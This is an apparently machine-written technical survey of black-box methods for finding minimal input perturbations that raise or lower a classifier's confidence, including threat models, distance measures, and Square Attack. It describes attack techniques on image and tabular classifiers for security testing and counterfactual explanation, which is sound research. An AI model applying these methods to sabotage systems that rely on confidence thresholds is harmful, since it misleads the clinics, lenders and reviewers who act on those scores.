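# Black-box methods for finding minimal input changes that alter a classifier's uncertainty

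## What a classifier's uncertainty is and who would want to change it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers also output a number that expresses confidence in the assignment, and people and software act on it. For example, a clinic sends the doubtful scans to a specialist, and a lender approves only the clear cases. The methods described here look for the smallest change to an input (the *perturbation*) that raises or lowers this number. The person searching cannot see inside the model and can only submit inputs (*queries*) and read the outputs. Security researchers run such searches to learn how easily somebody could tamper with the number. The same searches can serve as explanations, because a small change that greatly lowers the confidence indicates what it depended on.

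### From class probabilities to a measure of uncertainty

An image classifier might have three classes: cat, dog and fox. Its last layer computes one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If one photograph gets 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for fox, and a second gets 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, the predicted label is cat for both. *Confidence* is the probability of the predicted label, which is 0.90 for the first photograph and 0.48 for the second. The *margin* is the confidence minus the probability of the runner-up, which is 0.83 for the first and 0.06 for the second. *Predictive entropy* is the sum of −p log p over all the classes. With natural logarithms, it is 0.39 for the first and 0.95 for the second. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches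 its maximum of log 3, about 1.10, when all three classes are equally likely.

The measures agree here, but they can disagree. The probabilities 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 and the probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 have the same confidence (0.50). The first set is far less certain by margin (0.01 against 0.25), but the second is less certain by entropy (1.04 against 0.74). Anyone trying to make a model less certain therefore has to choose a measure first, because the choice affects which perturbation is best.

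All three numbers come from one pass through one network, which limits what they can measure. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches a two-class problem in which a point far from all the training data still gets probability 1 for one class. The network extrapolates a score for that point, and softmax turns the score into near-certainty.

### Uncertainty from several predictions

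One remedy is to train several networks and see whether they agree. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train five networks by default and average their probabilities. Each network trains on the whole training set, but starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. This *deep ensemble* takes five times as much training as a single network.

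Gal and Ghahramani's own method, *Monte Carlo dropout*, needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network many times, and average the outputs. The spread of the outputs is a measure of uncertainty. They show that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which uses a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single setting.

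Averaging several predictions hides how much they disagree. Suppose four networks each assign probabilities to two classes. If all four output 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, with entropy 0.69. The average and its entropy are the same if two networks output 0.99 for the first class and the other two output 0.99 for the second. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the first case to several doctors who each find the symptoms too ambiguous for a diagnosis, and the second to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses. Ambiguity in the data itself is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives a coin toss as the pure case, because no amount of data improves on a forecast of one half. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and disagreement among networks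 is the usual sign of it.

The common way to separate the two is to subtract the average of the networks' individual entropies from the entropy of their averaged probabilities (the predictive entropy). The remainder, called the *mutual information*, measures the epistemic part. For the four undecided networks it is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, and for the four contradictory ones it is 0.69 − 0.06, or about 0.64. Smith and Gal point out that low predictive entropy guarantees low mutual information, because mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. A perturbation that pushes predictive entropy towards zero therefore pushes mutual information towards zero too. Raising predictive entropy does not guarantee that either particular part rises, and someone who sees only the averaged output cannot tell which part has changed.

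Researchers dispute how real the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, take a case like the contradictory networks, where only two fully certain predictions remain possible. Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if defined by disagreement, but close to zero if defined by how many candidate models are left. Heiss and colleagues answer that both situations deserve the label "very high" and that their exact order seldom matters in practice. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises a harder objection. It proves that uncertainty can be wholly epistemic by the mutual-information formula and still survive any quantity of ordinary training data, even though a single observation obtained in another way would remove it. Defenders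 of the division, whose case *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises, reply that "reducible" always means reducible given some stated set-up. In an example from Heiss and colleagues, whether a house sells within a month looks like chance when a model is given only price and floor area, and much less so when it is also given the location.

According to *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026), an experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues found that measures of supposedly aleatoric uncertainty were better than epistemic measures at flagging inputs unlike the training data, a task usually given to epistemic measures. A claim to have raised a model's "epistemic uncertainty" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula used to calculate it.

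### Calibration, and predictions a system declines to make

Whether a confidence score deserves belief is a separate matter from how one computes it. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure the shortfall they sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin counted according to its size:

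$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the number of predictions overall. Guo and colleagues found that a small five-layer network of an older design was close to calibrated on a standard image set, whereas a 110-layer network was more accurate and much too confident. Heiss and colleagues still describe modern networks as often badly calibrated in 2026, though the evidence they cite for it is the 2017 paper. They add that deep ensembles are not calibrated by nature either.

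A well-calibrated score may not help separate correct predictions from mistakes. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 has an ECE of zero, but its score is the same for both. *Selective prediction* depends on a score that separates them, because the system answers only when confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps handing the case to a person. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies this approach, keeping the most confident predictions and referring the rest.

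The table below lists ten invented predictions by the three-class model, from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk of using that row's confidence as the threshold and accepting every prediction at or above it.

| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.96 | yes | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.93 | yes | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.91 | no | 0.4 | 0.25 |
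| 0.85 | yes | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | yes | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.74 | yes | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.66 | no | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.58 | yes | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.52 | no | 1.0 | 0.30 |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the *risk-coverage curve*. On real data the curve is smoother. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) shows one for an image classifier whose error rate is about 0.29 when it answers everything and about 0.06 when it answers only the more confident half. The paper summarises the curve by the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), which is the mean of the selective risks over all thresholds. The AURC of the ten predictions is 0.153. If the three mistakes were at the bottom of the list, it would be 0.065, the best possible for a model with 70% accuracy. The ECE of the same ten predictions, with bins 0.2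 wide, is 0.093.

Now suppose somebody perturbs the eighth input so that its wrong prediction gets confidence 0.97 instead of 0.66. No label changes and accuracy stays at 70%, but AURC nearly doubles, to 0.287, and ECE rises to 0.216. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) rewrites AURC as an average of errors in which each error has a weight of −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with confidence no higher than its own. This weight rises steeply for the most confident predictions, so a single confident mistake can raise AURC a lot. In the finite-sample version of the formula, a mistake in the most confident of ten predictions counts about 29 times as much as a mistake in the least confident.

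*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) shows that ECE would reach its worst case, 1 − q/K for a model with accuracy q and K classes, if an attacker could push every wrong prediction to confidence 1 and every correct one down to 1/K. For the ten predictions, that is 0.77. An attacker can only approach this limit, since all the classes tie at exactly 1/K.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC adds up the wrong quantity, selective risk, over thresholds, and that subtracting the best achievable AURC, a common correction, still leaves a score that depends on the model's overall accuracy. AURC is also sensitive to small choices in how it is computed. In the Pap smear work, the AURC of predictions pooled from five test rounds can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate AURCs, because each round had its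 own recalibration. An attack on confidence calls for a before-and-after comparison on the same inputs, with the same labels and procedure, which avoids most of these problems.

### What the searcher can see

How hard the search is depends mostly on what a query returns. The levels run from everything to nothing:

- **The full model.** With *white-box access* the searcher has the parameters and can compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that raises or lowers confidence fastest.
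- **Class probabilities.** With *score access* the searcher has no gradient but can try a change, read the new probabilities and keep the change if it helped.
- **A degraded score.** A service may round its confidence to two decimals, so that most small changes appear to do nothing. Or the score may be an average over a limited number of random dropout passes. Then the same input gets slightly different scores on different queries, and an apparent improvement may be luck. Repeating a query four times and averaging halves the noise, at four times the cost.
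- **The label only.** With *label-only access* the searcher cannot watch confidence at all. The one visible event is a change of label, which marks the place where the margin has shrunk to zero.
- **No queries.** The searcher works on a *surrogate model*, one that he or she owns, and relies on the perturbation having a similar effect on the hidden one.

All but the first are forms of *black-box access*, a phrase authors use loosely. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) use it to mean that the attacker can query only for labels, and they get the missing gradients from surrogate models. The black-box attacks of Obadinma and colleagues read the model's probabilities after every trial. The success rates in the two papers therefore measure different things, although both kinds of attack are called black-box.

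### Sabotage, testing and explanation

Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a company that lends money to the applicants its model most confidently expects to repay. A saboteur wants the company to lend to people who will default. The company monitors its model's accuracy for signs of tampering, but an attack that changes the model's confidence without changing any labels leaves accuracy the same. Galil and El-Yaniv's Attack on Confidence Estimation does this by lowering the model's confidence in correct predictions and raising it in wrong ones.

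Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish two aims. An *overconfidence attack* lowers uncertainty so that people trust outputs they should question. For example, police officers who rely on an automatic crowd count may accept a figure that is far too low because of bad lighting. An *underconfidence attack* raises uncertainty until the system is of little use, for instance by sending a doctor many tumour images that didn't need a second look. Ledda and colleagues allow the prediction to change as well, but Obadinma and colleagues require the label to stay the same. From here on, both terms refer only to attacks that leave the label unchanged.

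*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) provides some direct evidence that changing a classifier's uncertainty can harm a system that relies on a threshold. It reports attacks on a network that used predictive entropy to separate familiar images from images of a foreign kind. Accepting only low-entropy cases gave high accuracy before the attack, but afterwards accuracy dropped sharply at every threshold. Lowering the entropy of foreign images was harder than raising that of familiar ones. The network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, so the experiment shows that such attacks can work but is little guide to how large a perturbation a large model would withstand.

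A model's owner can also have a motive to change its uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away a certain group without visibly refusing anyone. The lender trains its model to label these applicants correctly but with low confidence, so that the abstention rule sends them to a tedious review. The lender changes the model, not the inputs, so this is not an example of the search described here, but it gives an outside auditor a reason to probe how confidence varies between applicants.

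The other purpose is to inform. An applicant whose file has gone to manual review may reasonably ask what was unclear about it. A useful answer, called a *counterfactual* explanation, describes a nearby file that the model would have decided with confidence, such as the same application with a longer record of employment. Finding that file is mathematically the same problem as the saboteur's, since both involve searching for the closest input at which uncertainty reaches some target, but "closest" should mean something different in each case. The saboteur wants a change that nobody notices, even if it is spread thinly over thousands of pixels. For the applicant, the change has to be one that a person can read and that could happen in life.

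### How this differs from an ordinary adversarial example

An *adversarial example*, in the usual sense that Smith and Gal record, is an input very close to a real one that the network classifies wrongly with a high score. For the first photograph above, an ordinary attack has to raise the score for dog or fox above the score for cat. An underconfidence attack might keep the label "cat" but lower its score from 0.90 to 0.40, with dog at 0.35. An overconfidence attack on the second photograph might also keep the label "cat" but raise its score from 0.48 to 0.95.

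Galil and El-Yaniv argue that perturbations of this kind are inherently smaller because they need not carry the input across the *decision boundary*, the surface where the predicted label changes. The argument is sound for perturbations that lower the margin. Probabilities change continuously with the input, so any path to a different label first passes through inputs that keep the old label but have ever smaller margins. The argument does not extend to raising confidence, which requires moving the input away from the boundary by a distance that depends on the target and the model.

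Success also becomes a matter of degree. An ordinary attack fails if it stops short of the boundary, but in the table, an attack does some damage as soon as one wrong prediction overtakes one correct one. The most valuable targets are inputs the model already gets wrong, which ordinary attacks mostly pass over. An image has a true label, but as Ledda and colleagues observe, nobody can look up its true uncertainty, so a single altered score can't be shown to be wrong. They define a successful attack as one that breaks the statistical link between high uncertainty and error, which takes many inputs to establish.

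## Stating the search: target, distance and constraints

Before sending a query, the searcher has to choose a measure of uncertainty, a target value for it, and a distance for judging how small a change to the input is. The search may also have rules about which inputs are allowed and whether the predicted label may change. Two people who make these choices differently can correctly find different "smallest" perturbations for the same photograph and model.

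### Two forms of the problem, and a third

Let $x$ be the original input, $\delta$ the perturbation, $u$ the chosen measure of uncertainty and $\tau$ its target value. The search for the smallest change that makes the model unsure enough is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(x+\delta) \ge \tau,\quad x+\delta \in \mathcal{X}$$

where $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the perturbation and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of valid inputs, such as images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1. To make the model more certain, reverse the first inequality. The other standard form fixes a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and asks how far uncertainty can move within it:

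$$\max_{\delta}\ u(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,\quad x+\delta \in \mathcal{X}$$

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compare about a hundred attack implementations in *AttackBench* and call these two families MinNorm and FixedBudget. They address ordinary misclassification, but *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) states the same two problems in terms of a loss that must exceed a threshold, and an uncertainty measure can replace that loss.

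The first form suits an applicant who wants to know the smallest change that would be enough. The budget form, which Obadinma and colleagues use, suits a tester who wants to know how much damage an unnoticeable change can do. An attacker doesn't always want the largest effect the budget allows, though. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, the attacker can choose a target value, such as a particular entropy, and search within the budget for the input that comes closest to it. An attacker might prefer a believable value such as 0.85 because 1.00 would look suspicious.

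A method built for the budget form can also solve the first form approximately. The search starts with any budget, halving it after each success and doubling it after each failure, until it has found a budget that misses the target and one twice as large that reaches it. Bisection then narrows the range by repeatedly testing the midpoint. In the two-class model worked out below, the confidence starts at 0.90 and the target is 0.80. A budget of 1 lowers the confidence to 0.55 and a budget of 0.5 lowers it to 0.77, but a budget of 0.25 lowers it only to 0.85. Testing three midpoints places the smallest sufficient budget between 0.375 and 0.406, and the exact value is 0.405.

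Bisection works because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best reachable uncertainty never falls as the budget grows. It also requires each run to find that best value. If a run misses a solution that exists, bisection moves on to larger budgets and returns a distance that is too large. Six runs of 500 queries each use 3,000 queries for one input. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) avoids the outer loop by adjusting the budget at every step while it improves the perturbation, but its steps need gradients. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that the minimum-norm problem for misclassification has no closed-form solution, and that the distance a solver returns is only an upper bound on the true minimum. Both points also hold for a target uncertainty.

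Work on explanations often uses a third form, which minimises $\lambda$ times the failure to reach the target plus the distance. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats $\lambda$ as the trade-off between reaching the target and staying close to the original input. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) minimise uncertainty plus a weighted distance, and choose the weight for each data set so that the two terms have similar magnitude.

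This form is convenient for optimisers that can't handle constraints, but *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) calls its stability "a major concern". In the two-class model, for example, suppose a searcher minimises $\lambda$ times the confidence plus the distance, and goes no further than the decision boundary. The best choice is to change nothing if $\lambda$ is below about 2.75, and to go all the way to the boundary if it is larger. No value of $\lambda$ gives a confidence of 0.80, because each step towards the boundary lowers confidence by more than the step before. Penalising the squared difference from 0.80 instead removes the jump, but the search always stops slightly short of the target.

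### Measuring the size of a change

Four distances are common. The $\ell_0$ distance is the number of input values that changed, and $\ell_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the changes. The $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the size of the largest single change. Two of these distances can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. The table compares two ways of altering a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, which consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1.

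| Perturbation | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One number goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faint change to the whole image is about 32 times smaller than the single bright spot in $\ell_\infty$, but 96 times larger in $\ell_1$. An attacker who wants to hide a change in a photograph therefore usually limits $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$. An $\ell_0$ limit suits an attacker who can change only a few pixels but can set them to any value. Obadinma and colleagues tried both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets and found that the $\ell_\infty$ attacks harmed calibration more. We can learn little about the distances themselves from that comparison, since a budget in one has no natural equivalent in the other.

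A loan file has perhaps twenty entries in unrelated units, so without weighting, a change of 1,000 in income would count far more than a change of ten years in age. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* uses an $\ell_1$ distance that divides each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the feature's values from their median. If that is 8,000 for income and 10 for age, then 4,000 more income and five more years of age each add 0.5 to the distance. The paper prefers $\ell_1$ because the resulting counterfactuals differ from the original in only a few factors, so people can follow them. *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) instead uses $\ell_2$ to encourage small changes across all the features, and keeps $\ell_1$ for cases where as few features as possible should change.

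Some inputs have no such geometry. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack models that classify the nodes of a network, such as bank accounts connected by transactions. They measure a perturbation by the number of links added or removed, and change only links that touch the targeted node, reasoning that a fraudster controls little else.

The set $\mathcal{X}$ has to exclude impossible inputs, whichever distance is used. Fixed ranges are enough to keep pixel values valid, but they don't guarantee that an altered loan application describes a plausible person.

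### Choosing the measure of uncertainty

With two classes, confidence, margin and entropy always rank inputs in the same order, so the choice between them affects only the numerical target. With three classes they can disagree, and with more classes they can disagree by much more. In a model with 100 classes, a margin of zero could mean that two classes split all the probability equally, with a confidence of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.69, or that all 100 classes tie at 0.01, with an entropy of 4.61. A search that only minimises the margin would stop in either case.

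Obadinma and colleagues use the margin to make a model less confident, and one minus the confidence to make it more confident. Dang and colleagues object to using the margin, because the margin between two classes can be small even when the model is far from the worst case, in which every class is equally likely. They instead minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from uniform. For $C$ classes this equals $\log C$ minus the entropy, so minimising it maximises entropy. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, this change alone raised the expected calibration error (ECE) after the attack for all nine recalibration methods tested. With the simplest method, ECE rose from 0.048 to 0.073. On the related CoraML data, ECE rose for seven methods and fell for two.

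Part of the entropy objective's advantage may be specific to network data. Dang and colleagues report that many margin-based attacks ended before making any change, mostly on predictions with confidence around 0.55, because altering a single link was enough to flip the label. An image attacker could try a smaller step, but one link is the smallest possible change to a network. The entropy objective is also only better if the attacker needs to spread probability over many classes. If a clinic refers every scan with confidence below 0.6, two classes at 0.5 are enough to trigger a referral. The natural choice of objective is the number that the system under test acts on.

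Disagreement among models is another kind of target. Antorán and colleagues plot the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of a two-class Bayesian logistic regression. Aleatoric uncertainty is high where the classes overlap, and epistemic uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. A searcher would therefore move the input towards the other class to raise aleatoric uncertainty, and away from all the data to raise epistemic uncertainty. A searcher who sees only averaged outputs cannot use either target.

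### Whether the label may change

Underconfidence and overconfidence attacks must keep the predicted label. Obadinma and colleagues enforce this by discarding any step that changes the label. Dang and colleagues allow the label to change during the search, then switch to an objective that pushes it back.

The condition matters most when the search is lowering confidence. When the search raises confidence by maximising the probability of the original label, no other class can be more probable once that probability exceeds 0.5. Minimising entropy can change the label, because entropy doesn't depend on which class the model becomes sure of. For the photograph with 0.48 for cat and 0.42 for dog, the nearest low-entropy input might well be one that the model confidently labels as a dog.

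A search can allow the prediction to change or hold it fixed. Antorán and colleagues include an optional penalty on changing the prediction but set its weight to zero in their main experiments, so their method looks for the nearest input with low uncertainty, whatever the prediction. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, hold the predicted class fixed and let the user set the threshold. In their example, a model predicts with a score of 57.8% that a person earns less than $50,000, and the user asks why the score isn't below 45%. Changing the occupation from service work to manager lowers it to 30.1%, with the same prediction. The score can't be confidence in the sense used here, because with two classes the larger probability is never below 50%, which would make the user's target impossible to reach.

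### An exact answer for two classes

For logistic regression, the simplest two-class classifier, the smallest perturbation has a formula. The model computes $z = w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and gives one class the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Solving for $z$ gives

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is the *log-odds* of that class. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the log-odds by $w \cdot \delta$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this change is at most $\|w\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$ in size, and it reaches that maximum when $\delta$ points along $w$ or directly against it. The smallest perturbation that moves the probability from $p$ to $p'$ therefore has length

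$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{1}{\|w\|_2}\left|\,\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\,\right|$$

This is the change in log-odds divided by the norm of the weights. Suppose the norm is 2 and the starting confidence is 0.90, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.20.

| New probability of the original label | Log-odds | Change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | +2.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.81 | 1.45 | −0.75 | 0.37 |
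| 0.80 | 1.39 | −0.81 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 (label about to flip) | 0 | −2.20 | 1.10 |

Raising confidence by 0.09 takes more than three times the distance of lowering it by 0.09, and slightly more than flipping the label. This is because $p$ changes with $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, which shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. The difference almost disappears closer to even odds. Moving from 0.60 up to 0.70 takes a distance of 0.22, and moving down to 0.50 takes 0.20.

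Extrapolating from the slope at the starting point would give poor distance estimates here. At 0.90, confidence changes by 0.18 per unit of distance. The linear estimate is therefore 0.50 for the move up to 0.99, where the true distance is 1.20, and 0.56 for the move down to 0.80, where the true distance is 0.41. Log-odds change at a constant rate in this model, so a searcher who can read probabilities does better to convert them to log-odds first.

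Other distances need only a different denominator. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, treat a probability threshold as a shifted decision boundary and divide the gap by the *dual norm* of the weights. For $\ell_1$ that is the largest weight in absolute value, and for $\ell_\infty$ it is the sum of the absolute weights. With two features weighted 1.6 and 1.2, whose $\ell_2$ norm is 2, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 looks like this:

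| Distance minimised | Smallest value | Decrease in feature 1 | Decrease in feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The $\ell_1$ solution puts the whole change on the most influential feature, as an explanation should, while the $\ell_\infty$ solution changes every feature by the same amount. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) derives the matching solutions to the budget form for the logistic loss. The $\ell_2$ solution moves the input by the full $\varepsilon$ along $w$, and the $\ell_\infty$ solution moves each feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

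The choice of distance also affects how much an explanation reveals about the model. For a linear model, the change from an input to its exact $\ell_2$ counterfactual is parallel to the weights, so Otto and colleagues can recover the entire boundary from one counterfactual. With $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$, their method needs one more counterfactual than there are features.

### What changes in a deep network

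Extra classes complicate the formula even if the model stays linear. *DeepFool* (2015) finds the nearest label change by measuring the distance to the boundary with each rival class and taking the shortest. That rival need not be the runner-up, so a search that begins by raising the runner-up's score may make a larger change than necessary. According to *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), the distance to each boundary is the gap in raw scores divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights, which is how fast the gap closes. If dog trails cat by 1 and the gap closes at 0.5 per unit of distance, the boundary is 2 away. If fox trails cat by 2 but the gap closes at 4 per unit, the boundary is only 0.5 away.

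A deep network has no single weight vector, so how fast the log-odds change depends on the input and the direction, but a weaker guarantee still holds. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that a label can flip only if the gap between the two highest raw scores is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the change in the raw scores. If the raw scores never move more than $L$ times as far as the input does, no perturbation shorter than the gap divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$ can flip the label. But $L$ is a worst case over all inputs, so the true distance to a label flip may be far longer, and someone without access to the parameters can't compute $L$.

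The asymmetry between lowering and raising confidence partly carries over from the logistic model to networks. In any network, raising confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 takes 2.40 units of log-odds, while lowering it to 0.81 takes 0.75. But unlike the logistic model, a network may need a different amount of input change per unit in each direction. Query counts on image classifiers are consistent with the asymmetry, since lowering confidence takes fewer queries than raising it.

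Even when lowering confidence takes a smaller change than raising it, the change can still be large, because many inputs start extremely close to certainty. *ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to stop people copying classifiers through their outputs, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The other nine classes together typically had a probability of about 0.0000008. In the logistic model with norm 2, such an input has log-odds of 14.0 and lies 7.0 from the boundary. Lowering its confidence to 0.90 takes a change of 5.9, so an underconfidence attack with that target saves only about a sixth of the distance of an ordinary attack. If the service rounds its scores to two decimals, the searcher sees 1.00 for the first 4.4 units and gets no sign of progress.

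## Random and evolutionary search when scores are visible

The simplest way to use visible class probabilities is to try random changes and keep the ones that help. This is *random search*, which Rastrigin introduced to optimisation in 1963. Most work since then has focused on choosing better changes to try.

### Proposing and accepting changes

To make a classifier less sure of its label, the search runs as follows:

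1. Submit the original input and note the predicted label and the margin.
2. Make a random change to the best input found so far, and trim the result so that it stays within the budget and remains a valid image.
3. Submit the new input.
4. If the label is the same and the margin is smaller, treat this as the new best input. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the margin reaches its target or the queries run out.

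Here is an invented run on the photograph that starts with 0.90 for cat:

| Query | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.83 | starting point |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.72 | keep |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.79 | discard, margin rose |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.14 | keep |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | – | discard, label is now dog |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.03 | keep |

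An ordinary attack would have succeeded at query 5. Here that query is wasted, and wasted queries become more common as the input nears the decision boundary.

The search only compares two scores to see which is better, so it chooses the same changes whether confidence is given as a probability or as log-odds. Rounding the scores makes the search less effective, because it then discards helpful changes that are too small to alter the rounded score.

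The number of dimensions is a bigger obstacle. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a random direction in a space that large is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about one over the square root of the dimension, or 1/388. A small random step therefore changes the score by roughly 1/388 as much as an equally long step along the gradient. Random search is practical only if its proposals are much better than uniform noise.

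### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses proposals designed for image classifiers. To cause ordinary misclassification, it minimises the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. For a correctly classified image, this difference is the margin, so the attack works as an underconfidence search until the label flips.

In the $\ell_\infty$ version, almost every pixel value in the image equals its original value plus or minus the budget $\varepsilon$. Each proposal changes a square at a random position. For each of the three colour channels, the search picks one random sign and sets that channel's values throughout the square to their original values plus or minus $\varepsilon$. If the loss falls, the search keeps the change.

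*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) gives a reason for using only the two extreme values. Over a small region, a model's loss is approximately linear in the pixels, and a linear function on a box always has a maximum at a corner. When the paper's experiments ran a gradient attack to convergence on CIFAR-10, most of the pixel changes ended up at the extremes. This reasoning applies to a search for the largest effect the budget allows, but an input with a confidence of exactly 0.80 may well lie in the interior of the box.

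The squares shrink during the search, so early proposals make large, crude changes and later ones adjust details. The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. In a run of 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries and four more times after that, until the squares are about 3 by 3 pixels.

The argument for squares rests on how convolutional networks process an image. The first layer slides a small filter, say 3 by 3 pixels, over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A perturbation can change one of these sums the most if it covers the whole filter window. If the search may change 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 4 by 9 rectangle 14, and a 3 by 12 strip 10. Pixels scattered across the image will probably contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that for a given number of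 pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the most windows.

They then tested each part of the design on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, attacking a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) with a budget of 0.05. All versions below eventually flipped every label.

| Pixels changed by each proposal | Random signs | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | one per number | 401 | 48 |
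| Scattered | one per colour channel | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per number | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per colour channel | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per colour channel | 73 | 11 |

The shape matters most, and much of the gain comes from compactness, since even a rectangle needs only 93 queries while scattered pixels need 339. All five versions start from an image covered in vertical stripes one pixel wide, and convolutional networks are unusually sensitive to this pattern. Starting the best version from random noise instead raises its average to 91 queries. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough in at least half of the successful attacks.

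Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that this kind of search converges, but only for squares with a separate random sign for every number, which needed 153 queries in the test. The proof assumes a smooth loss and no limits on the pixel values. It shows only that the search reaches a point where the loss's slope is close to zero, which may not be the best point within the budget.

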